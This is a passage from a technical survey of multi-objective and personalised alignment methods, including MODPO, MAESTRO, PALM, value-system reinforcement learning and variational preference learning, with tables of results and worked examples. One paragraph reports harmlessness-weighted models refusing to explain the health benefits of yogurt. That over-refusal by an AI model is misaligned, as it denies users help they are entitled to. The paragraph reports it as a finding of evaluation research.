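| 2 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 68% | 0.40 |
| −2 | 0.5 | 4 | 98% | 0.04 |
| −2 | 0.8 | 1.75 | 85% | 0.19 |

When the objectives conflict, the comparison has little effect at equal weights and more when helpfulness has a weight of 0.8. The weight can also determine which response training favours. Suppose 73% of people find the first response more helpful, which corresponds to a helpfulness margin of 1, and m is −2. Training on many such judgments moves βd towards w − 2(1 − w). This value is negative when w is below 2/3, which favours the safer response, and positive when w is above 2/3, which favours the more helpful one. For example, it is −0.5 at w = 0.5 and 0.4 at w = 0.8.

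In theory, MODPO produces the same policies as RLHF on the weighted sum. In tests on safety, Zhou and colleagues trained each model with MODPO in 4.0 GPU hours, compared with 13.8 for RLHF, and its trade-offs were at least as good overall. RLHF did slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because refusing is easy to learn. MODPO still needs a separate training run for each weight vector, though developers can reuse the harmlessness model.

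The formula also amplifies errors when w is low. It multiplies m by (1 − w)/w, which is 9 when w is 0.1, so any error in the harmlessness model's margin becomes nine times as large in z.

### Predicting which objectives conflict

An adjustable balance is only useful if the objectives conflict. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, tested whether developers can identify such conflicts before running MODPO. Their first measurement is the conflict rate, the share of response pairs in which the better response for one objective is the worse one for the other. Their second is the correlation between the scores a reward model gives the starting model's answers on the two objectives.

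Their first dataset was HelpSteer, in which people rated responses on several qualities. Each row of the table pairs helpfulness with another objective. The last column counts only clear improvements over the starting model.

| Second objective | Conflict rate | Correlation | Weights at which both objectives improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 2.7% | 0.98 | All |
| Coherence | 6.7% | 0.91 | All |
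| Complexity | 20.2% | 0.10 | 2 of 5 |
| Longer answers | 22.6% | −0.16 | Only 0.9 |
| Shorter answers | 77.4% | 0.16 | None |

A control for trading correctness against helpfulness would make users choose between two qualities that a single model can improve together. Concision did conflict with helpfulness. Raising the weight on helpfulness from 0.1 to 0.8 lengthened the average answer from 41 to 217 words and raised the helpfulness score from 0.573 to 0.696. Still, even when two objectives often conflict, a model can improve on one without getting worse on the other. At a weight of 0.4, answers averaged 84 words, compared with 202 for the starting model, and the helpfulness score was about the same.

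The prediction failed on UltraFeedback, a dataset that GPT-4 had rated. Honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following each had a correlation above 0.8 and a conflict rate below 20% with helpfulness. Yet MODPO lowered the score on the second objective at every weight. The trained models had begun to produce long, repetitive text, in some cases averaging more than 900 words.

When Tsoi and Dönmez generated the answers again with settings that discourage repetition, the answers were less than half as long and scored 0.10 to 0.15 higher. The models now scored above the starting model on helpfulness, honesty and instruction-following at every weight, but still below it on truthfulness. Much of the apparent conflict therefore came from how the models generated text. But the same reward model scored both sets of answers, so the test cannot show whether the new answers were better or the reward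 model just gives repetitive text lower scores. Tsoi and Dönmez suggest that GPT-4's ratings may also have encouraged long answers, since they were more closely related to length than the human ratings were.

### Filling the gaps between trained models

A developer with models for a few weights could serve users who want other weights by giving them the nearest model or by averaging the parameters of the two nearest. Tsoi and Dönmez tried both methods for helpfulness and harmlessness. They had models for helpfulness weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and trained models directly at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for comparison.

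On average, the nearest model differed from the directly trained model by 1.06 in reward and 2.32 in cost. Merged models differed by 1.11 and 1.18. These differences are substantial, since the average reward of the six original models ranged from −2.24 to 8.48. Merging matched the directly trained model almost perfectly at 0.5 but missed its reward by 2.06 at 0.9. Every merged model scored between its two neighbours, so merging could not reproduce a directly trained model that scored outside that range.

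Neither shortcut reliably matched direct training, but direct training was itself erratic. As the weight on helpfulness rose from 0.6 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, the average reward went from 4.47 to 3.54, then to 5.80 and 4.75. The researchers trained each model only once, so some of the gaps may come from chance differences between runs. A developer who needs a precise balance would have to test each model, whichever method produced it.

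### MAESTRO: training on the weights served worst

Lee, Cho and Park avoid merging by training one model for every weighting of the objectives. Their method, MAESTRO, puts the weighting in the prompt as a plain instruction, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a description of each objective. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model according to that weighting.

The developers have to choose which weights to practise on. If they draw weights mostly from the middle of the range, the model learns to balance helpfulness and harmlessness well but barely responds to weights for humour and helpfulness. Drawing more from the ends works better for humour. No fixed mix was best for both pairs, so MAESTRO changes the mix during training:

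1. It draws weights from the current mix, generates responses and scores them.
2. It shifts the mix towards weights with low scores.
3. It draws new weights from the updated mix and trains the model on them.

The mix is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random weights that add up to 1. Training only on the worst weight would be less stable, because the worst weight could change abruptly between rounds. The second step uses approximate ranks instead of raw scores, so that an objective with large scores does not dominate the mix.

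The table gives results for helpfulness and harmlessness on BeaverTails, a dataset with many harmful prompts. Hypervolume is the area of the score chart made up of points that at least one of a method's trade-offs matches or beats on both objectives, so a larger number means a better set of trade-offs. The last column gives each method's weighted score at the weights where it performed worst. Bone Soups is a variant of Rewarded Soups, and Panacea is another method that trains one adjustable model.

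| Method | Hypervolume | Lowest weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 0.76 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 0.41 |
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 0.29 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.32 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.02 |

MAESTRO took 8.95 GPU hours, less than half as long as any other method in the table. It also matched or beat the eleven separately trained models. In theory, a model trained for one weight vector should do at least as well on it as a shared model, so this result probably reflects differences in how well the training worked, and it does not show that models can be shared without losing performance.

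When a user asks which animals they can hunt for fun, the model lists some if the prompt puts all the weight on helpfulness, adds advice about laws and licences if the weights are equal, and refuses if all the weight is on harmlessness. It can also follow weights for a pair of objectives that it was not trained on together. When it did, its scores covered a range four to five times as wide as the untrained model's range with the same instructions.

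The method did less well on summaries, where the objectives were quality and faithfulness to the original text. It narrowly had the highest hypervolume, 1.478 to 1.470, but three of the four other methods did better at their worst weights. The two reward models ranked pairs of summaries almost independently, so there was little trade-off for the method to exploit. With a different reward model for quality, MAESTRO gave nearly identical summaries whatever the weights.

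Low scores are also an imperfect guide to where more training would help. A model may score badly at some weights because it has had too little training there, or because no model could do better. MAESTRO moves towards both kinds of weights. Comparing each score with the best achievable one would distinguish the two cases, but finding the best scores would require the expensive separate training runs that the method is meant to avoid.

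### A small portfolio of models

A provider may prefer a few fixed models that it can test thoroughly. In *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) present PALM, an algorithm that chooses a small portfolio of models. For every weight vector, the portfolio must contain at least one model whose weighted score is close to the best achievable, within limits that the provider sets.

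PALM starts with a grid of weight vectors and trains a model for a vector only if no existing model is provably good enough for it. Suppose that the highest achievable scores are 10 for helpfulness and 6 for harmlessness, ignoring the penalty for moving away from the starting model. At equal weights, no model can score more than their average, 8. An existing model that scores 10 on helpfulness and 5.6 on harmlessness would score 7.8, which is within 2.5% of that maximum, so training another model for equal weights would gain very little. A final step removes redundant models.

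In the largest test, which had four objectives and a grid of 14,911 weight vectors, PALM trained 11 or 12 models and kept five. Across four tasks, PALM's portfolios of three to six models generally came closer to the best scores than portfolios of the same size with evenly spaced or random weight vectors. Unlike these simpler methods, though, PALM trained more models than it kept.

Evenly spaced weights can produce models that give nearly the same answers. When asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, the model with equal weights answered almost the same way as one of the two extremes. PALM's weights of about 0.70 and 0.30 produced an answer different from both extremes. Kim and colleagues suggest that a provider could offer the portfolio as a menu, with example answers, to users who cannot state their weights. However, the mathematical guarantee covers only scores, and two models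 with similar scores could still differ in ways that matter to a user.

### What "80% harmless" means

In MAESTRO, "80% harmless" is a weight in a sum of reward scores, so its effect depends on the scales of the reward models, just as the tenant's weights depended on the range of rents. None of these methods guarantees that four out of five answers will be harmless, though a user might read the figure that way.

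Suppose helpfulness scores run from −10 to 10 and harmlessness scores from −1 to 1. A full answer to a dangerous question scores 8 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, and a refusal scores −8 and 1. If the user sets the weights to 0.2 for helpfulness and 0.8 for harmlessness, the full answer gains 0.2 × 16 = 3.2 on helpfulness and loses 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 on harmlessness, so it scores higher overall even though the user asked for 80% harmlessness. If the helpfulness scores are divided by ten, the gain falls to 0.32 and the refusal scores higher.

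MAESTRO's ranks do not solve this problem because they affect only the choice of objective weights to train on, and the model still learns from raw scores. Developers can rescale every reward to the same range, but a difference of the same size can still matter more for one objective than for another. As the kidney survey showed, a Bradley–Terry score measures how much people agree rather than how much is at stake. A reward model trained on clear-cut comparisons may therefore produce larger differences than one trained on close calls, giving its objective more influence at the same weight.

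In *One Model for All* (2026), He, Yang and colleagues give the numbers a different meaning. Their method, Multi-Objective Control, penalises a model if its average reward scores are far from the numbers in the prompt, so weights of 0.8 and 0.2 are partly target scores. Two systems could therefore respond differently to the same request, even if both followed it perfectly.

Tsoi and Dönmez scored their models with the cost model from Safe RLHF, which gives safe answers negative costs and unsafe answers positive ones. With all the weight on harmlessness, the average cost was −2.37. With 80% on harmlessness and 20% on helpfulness, it rose to 2.10, on the unsafe side. The test prompts included attempts to provoke harm, so ordinary conversations would probably give lower costs, but a user could not have guessed the result from the percentages. Developers could combine the two approaches by enforcing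 a limit on harm and letting users adjust the trade-off only within that limit.

### Whether users get the balance they want

Almost all the evidence for these methods comes from reward models. He and colleagues report that raising the weight on an objective always moved their model's scores in the right direction, but separately trained models did equally well on this test. The test checks only the direction of change, so it doesn't show that a user who sets the weight to 80% gets the balance they had in mind. Kim and colleagues similarly point out that a user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness may not get the behaviour they intended from a model with weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

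When a model is tested with the same reward models that trained it, their mistakes can also inflate its scores. Lee, Cho and Park scored the responses again with reward models that were not used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but Rewards-in-Context did much worse, which suggests that it had learned to score well on particular reward models. On HH-RLHF, models with a high weight on harmlessness refused to explain the health benefits of yogurt. The original harmlessness reward model gave these refusals high scores, but the new one scored them low.

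Dai and colleagues used human judges, but the judges compared answers for helpfulness and safety and had not chosen a balance between the two themselves. Zhou and colleagues list the lack of human evaluation as a limitation, and He and colleagues accept that human evaluation would provide stronger evidence. Most of the experiments also used models from 2023 with about 7 billion parameters, so we can learn little from them about how well current assistants would follow such weights.

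A direct test would let people choose a weight, show them unlabelled answers produced at several weights, and ask which they prefer. If they usually picked answers from the weight they had chosen, the control would work roughly as they expected. This test would not be enough for harmlessness, because a dangerous answer would often hurt someone other than the person who set the weight.

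## Value systems of a society: reinforcement learning with several rewards

The adjustable language models needed developers to choose the objectives and somebody to supply the weights. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) starts with only the names of some values. Its algorithm uses comparisons to learn what each value means in a given setting and how much weight different people put on it. It then provides a policy for each group of people with similar weights. The settings are multi-step tasks, such as fighting a fire, where early decisions limit later ones.

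### One reward for each value

Reinforcement learning usually treats such a task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system is in a state s and takes an action a, which earns a reward and leads to another state, possibly with some randomness. In the multi-objective version, the reward is a vector, here a list with one number for each of m values:

R(s, a) = (R₁(s, a), …, Rₘ(s, a))

A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions. Adding up the vectors along a trajectory gives a total for each value. Linear scalarisation then combines these totals into one number, using a person's weights.

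One of the paper's two test tasks has two values. "Professionalism" means following best practice, and "proximity" means saving lives whatever the consequences. The table shows some of the rewards when the fire is small, the equipment is not ready, the firefighter knows little about the building and someone is inside.

| Action | Professionalism | Proximity |
|---|---|---|
| Find out about the fire and the building | 1.0 | −0.5 |
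| Contain the fire | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Attack the fire without preparing equipment | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Evacuate someone once the fire is out | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Finding out about the building and then containing the fire earns (1.8, −0.3). Putting the fire out immediately and then evacuating someone earns (1.3, 1.7). A person prefers the first course only if their weight on professionalism is above 0.8.

### Learning meanings, weights and groups

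The algorithm shows people pairs of trajectories and asks which is better on each value and which they prefer overall. They can also answer that the two are equal. The answers about single values train a neural network to predict the reward vector. The network is the same for everyone, because Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that people nearly agree on what a value means and differ mainly in how much it matters to them. The algorithm learns the weights from the overall preferences. In both cases, the Bradley–Terry formula turns the trajectories' total rewards into the probability of each answer. For example, someone with equal weights scores the two courses above at 0.75 and 1.5, so the formula gives a 68% chance that they choose the second.

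The algorithm repeats two steps:

1. It assigns each person to the group whose weights contradict the fewest of their overall preferences, and merges groups whose weights are nearly the same.
2. It adjusts the reward network and the groups' weights to fit the answers better. The meanings of the values take priority over the weights, and an extra term encourages different groups to make different choices.

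The designers set only a maximum number of groups, and the algorithm can leave some of them empty.

Meanwhile, reinforcement learning trains a single policy network that takes a weight vector as an input, so entering a group's weights gives that group's policy. Every few hundred steps, people also compare recent trajectories from the policy. These comparisons are needed because training produces behaviour that the original data did not contain, and the learned rewards may be badly wrong for it.

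### Tests on simulated people

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues ran their tests entirely on simulated people, using 15 firefighters with five different weight vectors among them and 28 drivers with 14. In the driving task, a car has to reach its destination (achievement) while respecting pedestrians (safety) and avoiding bumpy roads (comfort). Within each task, all the simulated people shared the same true reward vector, and each had fixed weights. They were therefore far more consistent than the participants in the kidney studies, many of whom changed their answers within days.

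The researchers compared the new algorithm, SVSL-P, mainly with two other methods. SVSL, the group's earlier method, learns from a fixed set of comparisons. PbMORL collects more comparisons during training but does not form groups, so the researchers gave it evenly spaced weight vectors and matched each person to the closest one. As a reference, they also included envelope Q-learning, which was given the true rewards. The table shows how many of people's overall preferences each method predicted in new comparisons, and the hypervolume of its groups' policies (in units of 100,000 for driving).

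| Method | Preferences predicted, firefighting | Hypervolume, firefighting | Preferences predicted, driving | Hypervolume, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | – | 40.52 | – | 1.233 |
| SVSL-P | 96.8% | 38.83 | 90.8% | 1.175 |
| PbMORL | 92.2% | 31.39 | 89.0% | 1.191 |
| SVSL | 91.5% | 0 | 77.1% | 0.475 |

SVSL predicted the firefighters' preferences almost as well as PbMORL, but its policies were useless. A reward model can therefore do well on recorded comparisons and still fail once a policy acts on it. This supports asking about the policy's own behaviour.

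SVSL-P clearly did best at firefighting. In the driving task, it learned what the values mean better than PbMORL did, especially safety, where it matched 88% of the judgments and PbMORL matched 75%. Its policies were about as good as PbMORL's, and it used fewer groups. It usually found four groups of firefighters where there were five weight vectors, and four to six groups of drivers where there were 14. The researchers suspect that different weights often lead to nearly the same preferences among the available trajectories. Some groups with different weights ended up with the same policy. On average, only 47% of the firefighting groups' weights gave policies exactly on the true Pareto front, though most of the others came close.

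The number of questions is a bigger obstacle to using the method with real people. In the firefighting task, which ran for 200,000 steps, the algorithm asked 11 of the 15 simulated people about 300 pairs of trajectories each every 500 steps. That comes to about 88,000 pairs per person, with three judgments per pair. Participants in the kidney studies judged at most 60 pairs in a session. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that real use would require fewer questions. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) uses real data on train journeys, but it deals with single choices between routes, with no policy to train.

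### A compromise that no weights select

The simulated people all valued trajectories by weighted sums, so the tests could not show what happens when someone does not. Consider three options with scores on two objectives:

| Option | First objective | Second objective | Largest shortfall from (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With a weight of w on the first objective, A scores w, C scores 1 − w and B always scores 0.4. At least one of w and 1 − w is 0.5 or more, so B never scores highest. Yet B is on the Pareto front, because neither A nor C is better on both objectives. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning*, explain that a weighted sum finds only the convex parts of a front, those that bulge outwards. If the whole front curves inwards, as it does here, a weighted sum finds only the two ends.

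Chebyshev scalarisation (also spelled Tchebycheff) can select the middle option, B. It starts from an ideal point, usually the best score on each objective taken separately, and picks the option whose largest weighted shortfall from that point is smallest. The ideal point here is (1, 1). The method picks B with equal weights, and more generally when the weight on the first objective is between 0.375 and 0.625. Outside that range, it picks A or C.

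Chen and colleagues cite a theorem that some set of weights makes an option a Chebyshev winner if and only if no other option is better on every objective. This condition is slightly weaker than being on the Pareto front. For example, a fourth option scoring (0.5, 0.4) would tie with B at equal weights, even though it is better than B on one objective and no worse on the other. They would tie because each option's largest shortfall is 0.6.

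### The average outcome and the average utility

Choosing between A and C by coin flip gives an average outcome of (0.5, 0.5), which is better than B on both objectives. Its largest shortfall is 0.5, so a Chebyshev rule applied to average outcomes would choose the coin flip over B.

For some users, this would be a mistake. Suppose a user's utility is the lower of the two scores. A and C each give her 0, so the coin flip always gives her 0, while B gives her 0.4. The coin flip's average scores are both 0.5, so the utility of its average outcome is 0.5, but its average utility is 0. With linear weights, these two quantities are always equal, so a designer has to choose between them only when utility is nonlinear.

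The right choice depends on whether the user cares about the average outcome or about each individual one. If a delivery service alternates between fast routes and quiet ones, a customer with hundreds of deliveries a year may care only about the average. If a fire brigade's policy randomly sacrifices either the residents or the crew at each fire, the results look balanced on average even though every fire ends badly.

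The result also depends on whether utility is calculated at each step of a trajectory or from the total rewards. Suppose utility is the worse of two scores, and the first step earns (1, 0) and the second earns (0, 1). Adding the worse score from each step gives 0, but taking the worse of the totals, (1, 1), gives 1. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, stress that a nonlinear utility function has to be applied to the accumulated totals. This makes learning harder, because the best next action can depend on what the system has already earned. In this example, it should work on the second objective after earning (1, 0), but on the first after earning (0, 1).

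### Linear, Chebyshev and Pareto Q-learning compared

*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) compared three algorithms for multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) on small, game-like tasks. Two were versions of Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action in each state. One version combined the estimates for the different objectives linearly and the other by the Chebyshev rule, and the researchers trained each version separately for many weight vectors. The third, Pareto Q-learning, uses no weights. It tracks many possible combinations of future rewards and learns policies for different trade-offs in one run.

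In the first task, a submarine looks for treasure. Treasure further away is worth more but takes longer to reach. The Pareto front curves inwards and has ten solutions.

| Algorithm | Solutions found | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, 11 weight vectors | 2 | 777.66 |
| Chebyshev, 11 weight vectors | 3 | 779.28 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 |
| Complete front | 10 | 801.84 |

The linear version found only the two ends of the front, as the theory predicts. But its hypervolume was 97% of the maximum, so hypervolume can be high even when a method misses nearly every compromise.

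The Chebyshev version did much worse than the theorem might suggest. The theorem covers choosing the best of all complete outcomes, whereas this algorithm applies the rule at each step to estimates of future reward. Shah and Jeewa note that the algorithm may never reach the Pareto front. Both weighted versions also found some solutions during training and later lost them.

In the second task, an agent collects three kinds of shapes in a building with four rooms, and the true front is unknown. The linear version did better, with a hypervolume of 71 against 49 for the Chebyshev version, and it found more solutions. The two versions found entirely different sets of solutions. Pareto Q-learning could not run because it stores its estimates in a table, and this task has too many combinations of states and actions. Shah and Jeewa favour methods that learn many trade-offs in a single run, but their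 evidence comes only from the submarine task.

### Smoother nonlinear methods

Part of the difficulty with the Chebyshev rule is that it responds only to the largest shortfall. During training, the largest shortfall can switch suddenly from one objective to another, which makes learning unstable. Smooth Chebyshev scalarisation instead minimises

μ log(exp(w₁d₁/μ) + … + exp(wₘdₘ/μ))

where d is the shortfall on each objective and μ is a positive number that sets the amount of smoothing. When μ is close to 0, the formula behaves like the original rule. When μ is large, it behaves like a weighted sum. With equal weights in the three-option example, B wins if μ is below about 0.6, and above that A and C tie for first place. Too much smoothing therefore loses the compromise again. The smooth version does break the tie between B and the option that scores (0.5, 0.4), because every objective always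 counts for something.

In *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) studied the smooth version for policies that may act randomly. The average outcomes of such policies form a convex set, so a weighted sum can in principle reach any point on the front, but it often cannot single one out. Between A and C, for example, a weighted sum picks C if the weight on the first objective is 0.49 and A if it is 0.51, and at 0.5 every lottery between them ties. The ordinary Chebyshev rule picks a lottery that gives A with probability w, so a small change in the weight changes the lottery only slightly. Kubo and colleagues proved that the smooth rule also gives exactly one average outcome for each vector of positive weights, and that this outcome changes gradually with the weights. The proofs cover problems with finitely many states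 and actions but not the neural networks in their experiments. Their method also maximises the utility of the average outcome, so it could still give the user who cares about the worse score a coin flip that is worth nothing to her.

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the smooth rule can reach every point on the front even when all policies must satisfy safety limits. In principle, this makes it possible to combine a fixed limit on harm with an adjustable balance within that limit, as suggested for language models.

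Experiments suggest that smoothing helps, though less clearly than the theory does. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a set of test problems, reports that smooth Chebyshev scalarisation gave the most robust hypervolume on fronts that curve strongly inwards. Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, tested an algorithm that reduces μ during training but raises it again when improving one objective would damage another. On a task where a robot had to search for objects, limit its exposure and explore the area, the algorithm reached a hypervolume of 0.291, compared with 0.199 for a weighted sum and 0.122 for the original Chebyshev rule.

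Most of this gain came from parts of the algorithm other than the adaptation of μ. When Murillo-González and colleagues fixed μ at 5 and left the rest unchanged, the hypervolume was 0.290. When they removed the part that reduces conflicts between the objectives' updates, the hypervolume fell to 0.187. Adapting μ may still be useful because it avoids a search for a good value, and a fixed value of 5 did very badly for some weight vectors.

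### The case for several rewards

Vamplew and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning with several rewards is a natural tool for pluralism. Freedom, social harmony and environmental impact can each have their own entry in the reward vector. Like Hayes and colleagues, they want systems that can switch policies when priorities change. They describe a 2023 agent that does this by watching how a person reacts to each action. If the person seems displeased, the agent apologises, updates its model of what the person wants and selects another policy.

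The entries can also stand for people, with each person's utility as one objective and a welfare function to combine them. The generalised Gini welfare function sorts the utilities and gives the lowest the largest weight. Suppose the two scores in the three-option example are the utilities of two people, and the lower has a weight of 0.7 and the higher 0.3. B then scores 0.4, and A and C score 0.3 each. Nash social welfare takes the geometric mean instead, which is 0.4 for B and 0 for the others. Its ranking stays the same if one person's utilities are all multiplied by ten, which removes part of the problem of comparing people's scales, but the ranking still depends on what counts as zero for each person.

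In the most ambitious version, the entries stand for values, each person has their own utility function over them, and a welfare function combines the people's utilities. In 2024, Vamplew and colleagues knew of no system that did all this. The firefighter study, which Vamplew co-wrote, does part of it. Its method learns the values and the groups' weights but gives each group its own policy. If two groups have to share one fire brigade, somebody still has to decide between them.

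Most of the algorithms also work efficiently only with a few objectives, and most studies use two to four. Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory lists ten basic values, and a system with one objective per person could need thousands.

### Who names the values, and whether trade-offs are linear

According to Vamplew and colleagues, a system can serve a diverse group only if its objectives cover everything that any affected person considers relevant. The algorithm of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues cannot check whether its values meet this condition, because it receives the list in advance. Suppose a firefighter prefers cautious trajectories because she worries about injuries to the crew. Crew safety is not on the list, so the algorithm would probably give her a high weight on professionalism. That weight might predict her answers well until she saw a trajectory that followed best practice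 but put the crew in danger.

A complete list of values would not solve every problem. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) also starts from named values, and reports that correlations between values make it harder to learn how much weight a driver gives each one. If the fastest road is usually also the most comfortable, it is hard to tell from a driver's choices whether she cares about speed or comfort. People may also disagree about what a value means. One firefighter might think professionalism means following orders and another might think it means using her own judgment, but the shared reward network would have to learn a single meaning for both. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that future work let meanings differ between people.

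The learned weights also depend on the assumption that people make linear trade-offs. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues (2025) chose weighted sums to keep the models simple and interpretable, which makes sense if people are to inspect them. But the user who cares about the worse of two scores prefers B to both A and C. A weighted sum predicts that she prefers B to A only if the weight on the first objective is below 0.4, and that she prefers B to C only if it is above 0.6. No weights meet both conditions, so the algorithm would assign her to a group that misrepresents her. Giving B higher scores in the shared reward network would remove the contradiction, but the network would then make mistakes about people whose trade-offs are linear.

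A Chebyshev rule also makes assumptions about the ideal point and how much a person cares about the largest shortfall. Researchers could find out which rule suits a person by including compromises like B in the comparisons. The simulated firefighters could not have provided this evidence, because the researchers programmed them to use weighted sums.

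## Learning one user's preferences from a few comparisons

The firefighting algorithm grouped people by how much weight they gave to values its designers had named. But many differences between users have no agreed names, and a new chatbot user may answer only a few questions. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduces variational preference learning (VPL) for this situation. VPL uses a person's answers to a few comparisons to estimate a latent variable, a short list of numbers that summarises what the person wants. A reward model then uses these numbers to score responses for that person.

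### From answers to a latent variable

VPL trains an encoder and a reward model together. The encoder receives several comparisons and one user's choices in them, and outputs a probability distribution over the latent variable, z. The distribution is normal, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number in z, and a larger σ represents more uncertainty about the user. The reward model receives a response and a value of z and outputs a score. As in ordinary RLHF, the Bradley–Terry formula turns two scores into the probability of a choice, but in VPL that probability depends on z.

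The latent variable z represents the hidden context that pooled training ignores. The only extra information developers need is which comparisons came from the same person. They can also train a policy that takes z as an input by drawing random values of z and rewarding the policy according to each one. The encoder then estimates z for a new user from a few answers, and the policy adapts to that user without further training.

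### Two users and two answers

Suppose z is a single number, 1 for the half of users who want detail and −1 for the half who want brevity. A response's score is z times its length in hundreds of words. Anna and Ben each see two pairs of responses, and each pair has one response of 300 words and one of 100. For a user who wants detail, the longer response scores 3 and the shorter one scores 1, and this lead of 2 gives the longer response an 88% chance of being chosen. For a user who wants brevity, the longer response has a 12% chance.

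| Answers so far | Probability that the user wants detail |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Long | 88% |
| Long, long | 98% |
| Long, short | 50% |
| Short, short | 2% |

Anna picks the long response both times, so the probability that she wants detail is 0.88² / (0.88² + 0.12²), or 98%. Ben picks the short response both times. For a third pair with the same lengths, the model predicts an 87% chance that Anna will choose the long response and a 13% chance that Ben will. A pooled reward model trained on equal numbers of both kinds of user would predict 50% for each.

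This calculation is easy because z has only two possible values. When z is a longer list of numbers and the input is real text, the exact calculation is too hard, so the encoder learns to approximate it. The word "variational" refers to this kind of approximation.

### The training objective

Training maximises the following quantity, averaged over users:

E[log p(choice | z)] − κ × KL(q(z | answers) ‖ p(z))

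Here q is the encoder's distribution over z for a user, and E is the average over z drawn from q. The first term measures how well the reward model predicts the user's choices given z. It trains the encoder to put useful information about the user into z.

The second term is a penalty with strength κ. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. p(z) is the distribution the system assumes before a user has answered anything, usually with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Without the penalty, the encoder could give each user an arbitrary code that fits the recorded answers but is useless for predicting new ones.

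For a single number, the divergence is (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)/2. If the encoder gives Anna a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the divergence is about 1.44. Describing her this precisely is worthwhile only if doing so raises the first term by more than 1.44κ.

### Putting users on the same scale

Comparisons reveal only the differences between a user's scores, and often not the size of those differences. If a user always picks the longer response, scoring it 10 points higher or 50 points higher predicts those choices almost perfectly. Poddar and colleagues found that different values of z, the variable representing a user, led to scores of very different sizes. This makes it hard to train one policy for everybody, because the users with the largest scores can dominate training.

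Their solution replaces the raw score of response a with

average over other responses b of P(a chosen over b | z)

This number always lies between 0 and 1 and is in effect a response's Borda count, calculated for one user instead of a population. Like other Borda counts, it does not reliably show how much someone cares, so the method assumes that different users' numbers are on a common scale. In a simulated maze, policies trained on these numbers still did better than those trained on raw scores or on scores rescaled in simpler ways.

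### Choosing the next question

If everyone prefers a polite response to a rude one, asking Anna and Ben to compare the two won't help tell them apart. VPL therefore selects the comparisons whose answers are expected to reduce uncertainty about z the most, which are those with the highest mutual information with z.

In the example, the uncertainty before any question is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. Comparing a 300-word response with a 100-word one reduces it by 0.47 bits on average, and comparing a 400-word response with a 100-word one reduces it by 0.72 bits. Comparing the polite and rude responses doesn't reduce it if they are equally long.

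VPL selects the most informative set of comparisons from candidate sets taken from existing data, rather than writing new questions. In a simulated robot task, this gave the same performance with half as many questions. Poddar and colleagues suggest that the technique could also work for language models, but they did not test it there.

The best question for telling Anna and Ben apart is one that each finds easy and that they answer differently. Close calls, like those in the kidney studies, become useful once the system knows roughly what a user wants and has to learn exactly how much they want it.

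### Tests on artificial users

Poddar and colleagues tested VPL in three simulated robot environments. In one, an agent had to move through a maze to the user's preferred goal. In another, a robot arm had to put a box in the user's preferred place on a table. In the third, a household robot put a bowl in one of five locations, or tidied objects by function or by material. With a pooled reward model, the agent in the maze went to the wrong goal, and the robot arm put the box in a random place. VPL did better on every task, and in the maze it came close to a system that was given each user's goal.

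The language tests measured how often a reward model predicted a user's choice. In Pets, two users agreed on the best and worst of four animals and disagreed about the other two. The other dataset came from UltraFeedback, and each type of user in it always chose the response that GPT-4 had rated higher on one quality. The version with two types used helpfulness and honesty, and the version with four added instruction-following and truthfulness. The table gives accuracy for models based on GPT-2.

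| Reward model | Pets, disputed pairs | Pets, all pairs | Two types | Four types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.3% | 94.9% | 49.8% | 53.5% |
| Distributional | 70.6% | 95.0% | 49.6% | 52.9% |
| VPL | 100% | 100% | 74.8% | 61.5% |

The distributional model from Siththaranjan and colleagues can show that users disagree, but not which side a particular user is on. Poddar and colleagues summarise VPL's advantage as 10–25%, although in the table its gains over the standard model range from 5 to 37 points.

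These users were all simulated. Each followed one fixed rule, and the encoder had to recognise which of two or four rules it was. The researchers also removed the UltraFeedback pairs on which all user types agreed, which lowers a pooled model's score because it does well on such pairs. In Pets, the standard model was right 95% of the time when the test included pairs of this kind. In the language experiments, the researchers tested only the reward model and did not train a chatbot.

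In one test that allowed for inconsistent users, VPL still beat the other methods when the researchers reversed a quarter of the answers it received about each user. Participants in the kidney studies changed their answers less often than that, even on controversial questions. But the researchers reversed VPL's answers at random, whereas a real user's answers may drift in one direction as their rule changes.

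### When the reward model ignores the user

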